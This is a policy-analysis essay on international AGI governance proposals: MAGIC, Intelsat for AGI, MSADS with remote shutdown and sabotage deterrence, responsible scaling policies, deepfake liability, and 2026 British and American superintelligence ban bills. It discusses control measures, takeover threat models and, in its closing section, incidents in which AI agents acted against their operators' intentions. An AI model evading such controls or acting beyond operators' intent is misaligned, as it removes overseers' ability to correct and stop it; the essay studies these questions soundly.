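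A monopoly would also concentrate power. For this reason, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, very tentatively, that merging Western AGI efforts into one would probably do more harm than good. Competing developers have the expertise and motive to expose one another's malpractice, and competition pushes them to sell their best systems widely. Officials could write checks and balances into a single project's charter, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough.

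That analysis concerns Western projects, and a global monopoly would change both the benefits and the risks. Forethought saw little safety benefit in a Western merger partly because China would probably respond by speeding up. If China belonged to MAGIC, that race would end and the benefit would be larger, but no independent rival would remain anywhere.

In the extreme case, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). The project's governing board would decide whose instructions the system followed. If the system improved itself very quickly, outside governments might be too weak to overrule the board. The argument depends on how fast and how concentrated that improvement would be, which nobody knows. Forethought recommends putting several governments in charge, so that the others can resist if one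 turns authoritarian.

The 2023 papers do not describe a governing board for MAGIC, a voting rule or a way to dismiss the director. *Taking control* promises "democratic oversight" but does not explain how it would work. The natural reply to the worry about power is that many governments would have backed MAGIC, but a government deciding whether to join could not have learned from these papers who would control it.

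Hausenloy and colleagues also conceded that one secretive laboratory would probably make slower progress on safety than many independent groups. They suggested that MAGIC might become a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, and that outsiders could do some of the safety research. But every extra site would make leaks more likely. A better defence of the single laboratory is that slow research matters less when nobody is racing, although algorithmic progress would limit how long the world could safely wait.

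They also conceded that open membership conflicts with security. They wanted any country to be able to join, because each one that stayed out would weaken the ban, but a more international staff gives more governments a chance to place a spy. They proposed inviting every country into the moratorium and sharing the benefits with all of them, while admitting only a small, carefully vetted group of scientists to the research. Most members would therefore give up advanced AI and depend on an institution they could not see into. Countries that could never have built AGI might accept this, but the United States and China would presumably insist on taking part in the research.

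### Later designs

Three later proposals keep the joint project but differ on who would control it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat model to AGI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI resources but too few to keep up with the leaders alone. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), which builds directly on MAGIC.

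| Design | Members | Monopoly | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any country | Above 10^24 FLOP | Not specified |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, including the United States; others may buy in | Above 10^27 FLOP, unless it approves an outside run | United States has 52% of votes; major decisions need two-thirds |
| Bridge-power partnership | Countries other than the United States and China | None | Appointed managers, overseen by member states |
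| MSADS | Any willing country, ideally all | Above a threshold that falls as algorithms improve | International executive; a large minority of members can switch computers off |

Intelsat for AGI would have a monopoly like MAGIC's but a different purpose. It would hire one or more AI companies, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, and eventually build superintelligence. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but hopes that a project far ahead of its rivals would have time to pause at the most dangerous moments. Conjecture wanted to stop before reaching them.

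The voting rules would constrain the United States less than they seem to. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares, but these would carry no votes. If companies bought the full 23%, the United States' 52% of the shares would carry 67.5% of the votes (52 of 77), just over two-thirds. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, which would stop the United States from acting alone. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement.

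Forethought adds physical safeguards that would be harder to ignore. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock it. These measures answer the question Miotti left open, at least for the nine founders. China could join later, but not as a founder.

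Abecassis and colleagues worry mainly about dependence on American and Chinese AI. They report that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The partnership they propose would pool other countries' resources to build competitive models, and they cite CERN and Airbus as precedents. Airbus is the better comparison because European governments backed it to compete with American manufacturers.

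This would be the easiest of the four designs to start, because no existing project would have to stop. But it would add a competitor to the race that MAGIC was supposed to end. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would attract the best researchers and push rivals to behave better. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have already moved to American laboratories and may not want to leave.

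MSADS deals most directly with the danger of an unstoppable monopolist. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few monitored sites, and could cut off members that broke the rules. In return, a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could shut computers down remotely or impose a pause against the organisation's wishes. As a last resort, a single state could attack the data centres, which the organisation would deliberately build far from cities.

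The threat of attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner dominance. MSADS extends this threat to the international institution. It would be a real check on a captured or tyrannical organisation, but the low voting threshold would also let a minority hold up useful work until it got what it wanted. The missiles are harder to justify, because even a jointly run data centre is on some country's territory, and if that country has nuclear weapons, a strike meant to prevent a catastrophe could start a nuclear war.

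## What did the campaign ask of the Bletchley summit, and what followed?

As the summit of 1–2 November 2023 approached, the campaign's nearest rival was another safety proposal, the responsible scaling policy (RSP). An RSP is a company's voluntary set of rules linking further AI development to tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model shows a listed capability, such as giving real help in building a biological weapon, the company must strengthen its safeguards before going further. Anthropic and ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models, had both published versions in September. The British government put the idea on the summit's agenda, and *Taking control* was partly an attempt to keep it out of the summit's conclusions.

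### Five objections to responsible scaling

The paper's most important objection concerns the burden of proof. Under an RSP, a company may keep scaling until testers find that a model already has a dangerous capability. Miotti argued that companies in other high-risk industries must demonstrate safety first, and that waiting for proof of danger is self-defeating when the danger is extinction. Anthropic's policy reduced this problem by requiring tests at intervals during training and setting the warning threshold below the dangerous level, but it still allowed development by default.

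Miotti's second and third objections were largely correct. The second was that nobody could enforce an RSP. The company wrote the rules, chose the acceptable level of risk and kept the right to drop its limits. The third was that the safeguards for the most advanced systems did not exist, as Anthropic had admitted.

Miotti also complained that RSPs did not commit companies to anything concrete once they found a dangerous model. This was unfair to Anthropic, which had said it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind. His last objection was that the tests would need complete lists of dangerous scenarios and capabilities, which nobody had. That is true, but any regulator who tests models faces the same problem, including one who demands proof of safety.

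Paul Christiano, who ran ARC Evals' parent organisation, defended RSPs in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He agreed that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause would reduce risk further, but he thought it would be politically difficult and costly, and he did not want it to be the only option. He argued that RSPs could achieve most of the benefit with support from people who disagreed about the danger. He also argued that they would make regulation more likely, by giving outsiders a published standard to criticise and governments something to write into law. He said that if RSPs made regulation harder, that would be a serious reason to doubt them.

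Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that an RSP is a conditional pause. It sets out when a company must stop and what it must do to resume, whereas campaigners for an immediate pause often left the conditions for resuming vague. Hubinger also thought testers could get more reliable results by training a model on a dangerous task than by only prompting it.

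The two sides disagreed less about the danger than about how governments would use voluntary rules. Miotti expected governments to treat the rules as a substitute for law, while Christiano expected governments to treat them as a first draft of law.

Leahy objected to the defenders' strategy as well as their policy. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, another founder of Conjecture, criticised people who privately wanted AI development to stop but publicly asked for something milder because a halt seemed infeasible. Politicians rely on experts to tell them how serious a problem is. If each expert asks only for what others already consider reasonable, a halt will keep looking unreasonable even if many of them want one.

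This is a good argument for candour, but people can be candid without campaigning for a halt. Christiano had said openly that a global pause would be safer, and he still preferred to work on RSPs. Someone can also sincerely believe that asking for less would prevent more harm, because governments might agree to it.

### Affirmative evidence of safety

*Taking control* proposed instead to "gate" critical experiments. Before building or releasing a system, developers would have to give government inspectors affirmative evidence that its risk was acceptable. At a minimum, developers would need compelling evidence that the system would not deceive people on its own initiative. Miotti suggested they might also show that they understood how it reached its conclusions, could stop it from ever producing certain content and were aware of every fact it had learned.

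Miotti called these examples illustrative, and no developer could have met the last one, even for GPT-2. Miotti admitted that experts did not know how to supply such evidence, so the requirement would have amounted to a ban until someone invented new methods.

That is the right result to someone who thinks the next system might kill everyone, because whoever wants to take the risk should bear the consequences of not knowing, but people who think the chance is tiny would see it as a ban presented as a safety test.

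### What governments agreed to

Miotti asked either Britain or the United States to impose a national compute cap immediately, and suggested 10^24 FLOP. That country would then draft a treaty and present it at a second summit six months after Bletchley (a table in the same paper gives three months). Most of the major AI powers would sign within twelve months.

The paper also set out a scale for judging the summit. An "insufficient" result would leave companies to govern themselves. In an "adequate" one, governments would acknowledge that frontier AI posed an extinction risk and agree in principle to limit scaling, require proof of safety and build an international regime. An "excellent" one would include concrete limits and a commitment to end the race to AGI.

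In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They mentioned problems of control and said that developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They did not mention extinction, limit scaling or require anyone to prove that a system was safe. This was insufficient on Miotti's scale, although governments had at least agreed on common principles, which the paper had warned might not happen. Getting China and the United States to sign the same text was also an achievement, though the scale does not account for it.

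The timetable failed. Two days before the summit, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cap, but did not require them to get permission. The second summit met in Seoul in May 2024, roughly when Miotti had wanted governments to receive the treaty. There, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, effectively RSPs, setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would respond.

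### The polls

Miotti cited polls as evidence that the public would support the proposals. The paper's opening summary presents American and British results together, though they come from different surveys.

In the United States, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, found that 83% of respondents believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. It also found that 82% preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up, and that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

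ControlAI commissioned the British poll from YouGov. Of those polled, 78% supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI, 74% wanted the government to prevent AI from reaching superhuman capabilities, and 72% thought people should treat AI as an "incredibly powerful and dangerous technology".

The wording of the questions alone can't explain majorities this large, although that last phrase does invite agreement. The majorities show that people in both countries were worried and favoured caution. Miotti wrote that the proposals themselves had considerable public support, but none of the reported questions covered a cap of 10^24 FLOP or a single world laboratory, or mentioned a drawback such as losing access to ChatGPT.

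### Liability for deepfakes

In February 2024 the campaigners applied the same reasoning to deepfakes, which were already causing harm. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024) defined them as AI-generated voices, images or videos that people have not consented to and that a reasonable viewer would mistake for real. Billions of people can make a deepfake, but only a few companies train the models and supply the computers. Laws that punish only the people who make deepfakes will therefore miss most of those people, so Miotti and Wasil wanted to spread legal responsibility along the whole supply chain.

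| Party | Duty | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Creators and distributors | Do not make or spread deepfakes | Criminal prosecution and civil suits |
| Model developers | Stop models from producing deepfakes, show that users cannot easily get round the safeguards, and keep illegal material out of training data | Negligence |
| Model providers | Monitor users, detect attempts to make deepfakes and cut off offenders | Negligence |
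| Compute providers | Carry out the same checks on customers who rent computing power | Negligence |

A company accused of negligence could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable steps. The customer checks were modeled on banking rules, which require firms to verify who their clients are and report suspected money laundering. Miotti and Wasil did not set fines or prison terms in the paper, leaving those to the draft laws they offered separately to legislators.

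One of their examples was a January 2024 call in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. They argued that existing law might apply to the caller but not to the technology companies, and that under their proposal malicious users could get deepfake tools only through online services that monitored their users. That claim contradicts their observation that nobody can withdraw software once people have downloaded it. People would still have the deepfake models they had already downloaded, even if new rules stopped companies from publishing more.

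The campaigners handled other objections better. To protect free speech, they proposed exceptions like those for parody in copyright and defamation law. They rejected watermarks (hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated) partly because researchers had shown how to remove them, and partly because a sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even if everyone knows it is fake.

Like the compute cap, the proposal regulates the few companies at the start of the chain and makes them show that they have acted safely. But liability works much better for deepfakes than it could for extinction. A deepfake victim can sue, and a company that expects lawsuits will take more care. Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the campaign still needed rules that applied in advance for that danger.

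### From a compute cap to a ban on superintelligence

ControlAI set out a longer programme in *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti wrote with several colleagues. The first phase would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second would create stable international institutions, including a joint laboratory much like MAGIC, and the third would develop powerful AI that people could control. The plan kept compute thresholds and licences and added bans on particular kinds of system, such as AI that improves other AI and AI that can break out of its computing environment.

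In 2025 ControlAI proposed that Britain require a licence to train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP. This was milder than the 2023 cap because the threshold was ten times higher and companies could still get permission to exceed it. A country acting alone had good reason to set a looser limit, since companies could train their models elsewhere.

The British bill of 2026 has no FLOP threshold. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI drafted it and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

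This definition avoids the problem of algorithmic progress, since a dangerous system would be illegal however little compute it used. But, as with the treaty's ban on AGI, inspectors could apply it only once a system existed, when it might be too late. ControlAI therefore added controls on three kinds of "precursor":

- Resources, which must include compute. The home secretary could require major suppliers to record who uses their computing power, how much and for what purpose.
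- Skills, which must include hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction.
- "Accelerants", which must include automated AI research.

The controls on skills would reach much further than the bill's title suggests. A developer who tried to materially improve one of these skills would commit the main offence. If the improvement was unintended, the court would presume that the developer had run a substantial risk of helping to create superintelligence, and would convict if a reasonable developer would have acted differently.

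AI models' hacking ability has been improving very quickly. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, reported that in government tests, the length of the hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or grown roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, almost any new frontier model would probably count as a material improvement unless its developer found a way to limit this skill. The bill asks developers to try to limit it by filtering training data and by not rewarding hacking during training. But hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so this could make a model worse at the work its customers pay for.

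The rule on automated research is narrower. It would apply where an AI system shaped the goals or methods of AI research without a person approving them before each important stage. Laboratories could still use AI to write code under supervision.

For the main offence, an individual could go to prison for life and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The court would also normally order the model destroyed. Ignoring the rules on skills is meant to carry a separate fine, but the published draft attaches it to the wrong subsection, so the fine would not apply to anyone as written.

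Parts of the 2023 agenda survive in the bill. A company could not defend itself by showing that it had complied with a voluntary code, such as its own RSP. The government would have to seek a worldwide ban and rehearse its emergency plans every six months, much as Miotti had wanted officials to practise shutdowns. The offences would not cover work done wholly abroad, so they would apply to Google DeepMind in London but not to a model that OpenAI built entirely in the United States.

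### The government's reply

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP propose a law in a short speech. Such bills rarely pass without government support. Figueiredo (2026) reported the same day, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that ministers would not back this one, though they were exploring narrower measures on national security.

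Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change course. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and that it wanted Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a treaty. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

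Ministers gave their alternative later that month. Lord Wood said in a written answer about superintelligence that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That policy can deal with a faulty medical device, but it does little about a system that becomes dangerous inside the laboratory, which was the campaign's whole concern. Narayan (2026), writing to a Commons committee on 23 September, was less definite, saying that the full range of interventions remained under consideration.

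The Commons was due to give the bill its second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, on 13 November. That debate probably did not happen, judging by Davies (2026), *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, which described a backbench debate on 19 November as the first in the chamber on the subject. But "first" may not be strictly accurate, because Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced a similar debate for 26 October.

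By the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was using some of the campaign's language. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) reported his warning on 30 November. His office said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The 70 legislators got an international initiative, but not the ban they had asked for.

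### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their own bill for a ban on 23 September. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval to deploy such systems. The maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

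The definition is open to the same objection as the treaty's ban on AGI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to outlaw. The objection has some force, because "exceeds human cognitive ability" doesn't specify which abilities or which humans. Congress could fix this by limiting the definition to systems that outperform experts at nearly everything. The part about disempowering humanity is closer to what the sponsors fear, but it would be harder to test.

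### Which of this did ControlAI cause?

The evidence of influence is strongest in the British Parliament. ControlAI wrote Sobel's bill, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) also reported, and published the legislators' letter to Burnham. Sobel wrote that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians in supporting ControlAI's call for binding rules. In January 2026, Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support at the start of his question to the government about an international moratorium on superintelligence (debate record, Parallel Parliament, 2026).

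The American case is much weaker. ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, and the Sanders bill shares its aim, but neither fact shows that ControlAI helped write the bill.

Ministers also had other reasons to worry. In a statement the day before Sobel introduced the bill, Narayan attributed the government's concern to incidents over the summer in which AI agents had acted in ways their operators did not intend. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of the prime minister's evidence on 30 November, records him quoting a letter that had arrived from the AI Security Institute the day before. The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development.
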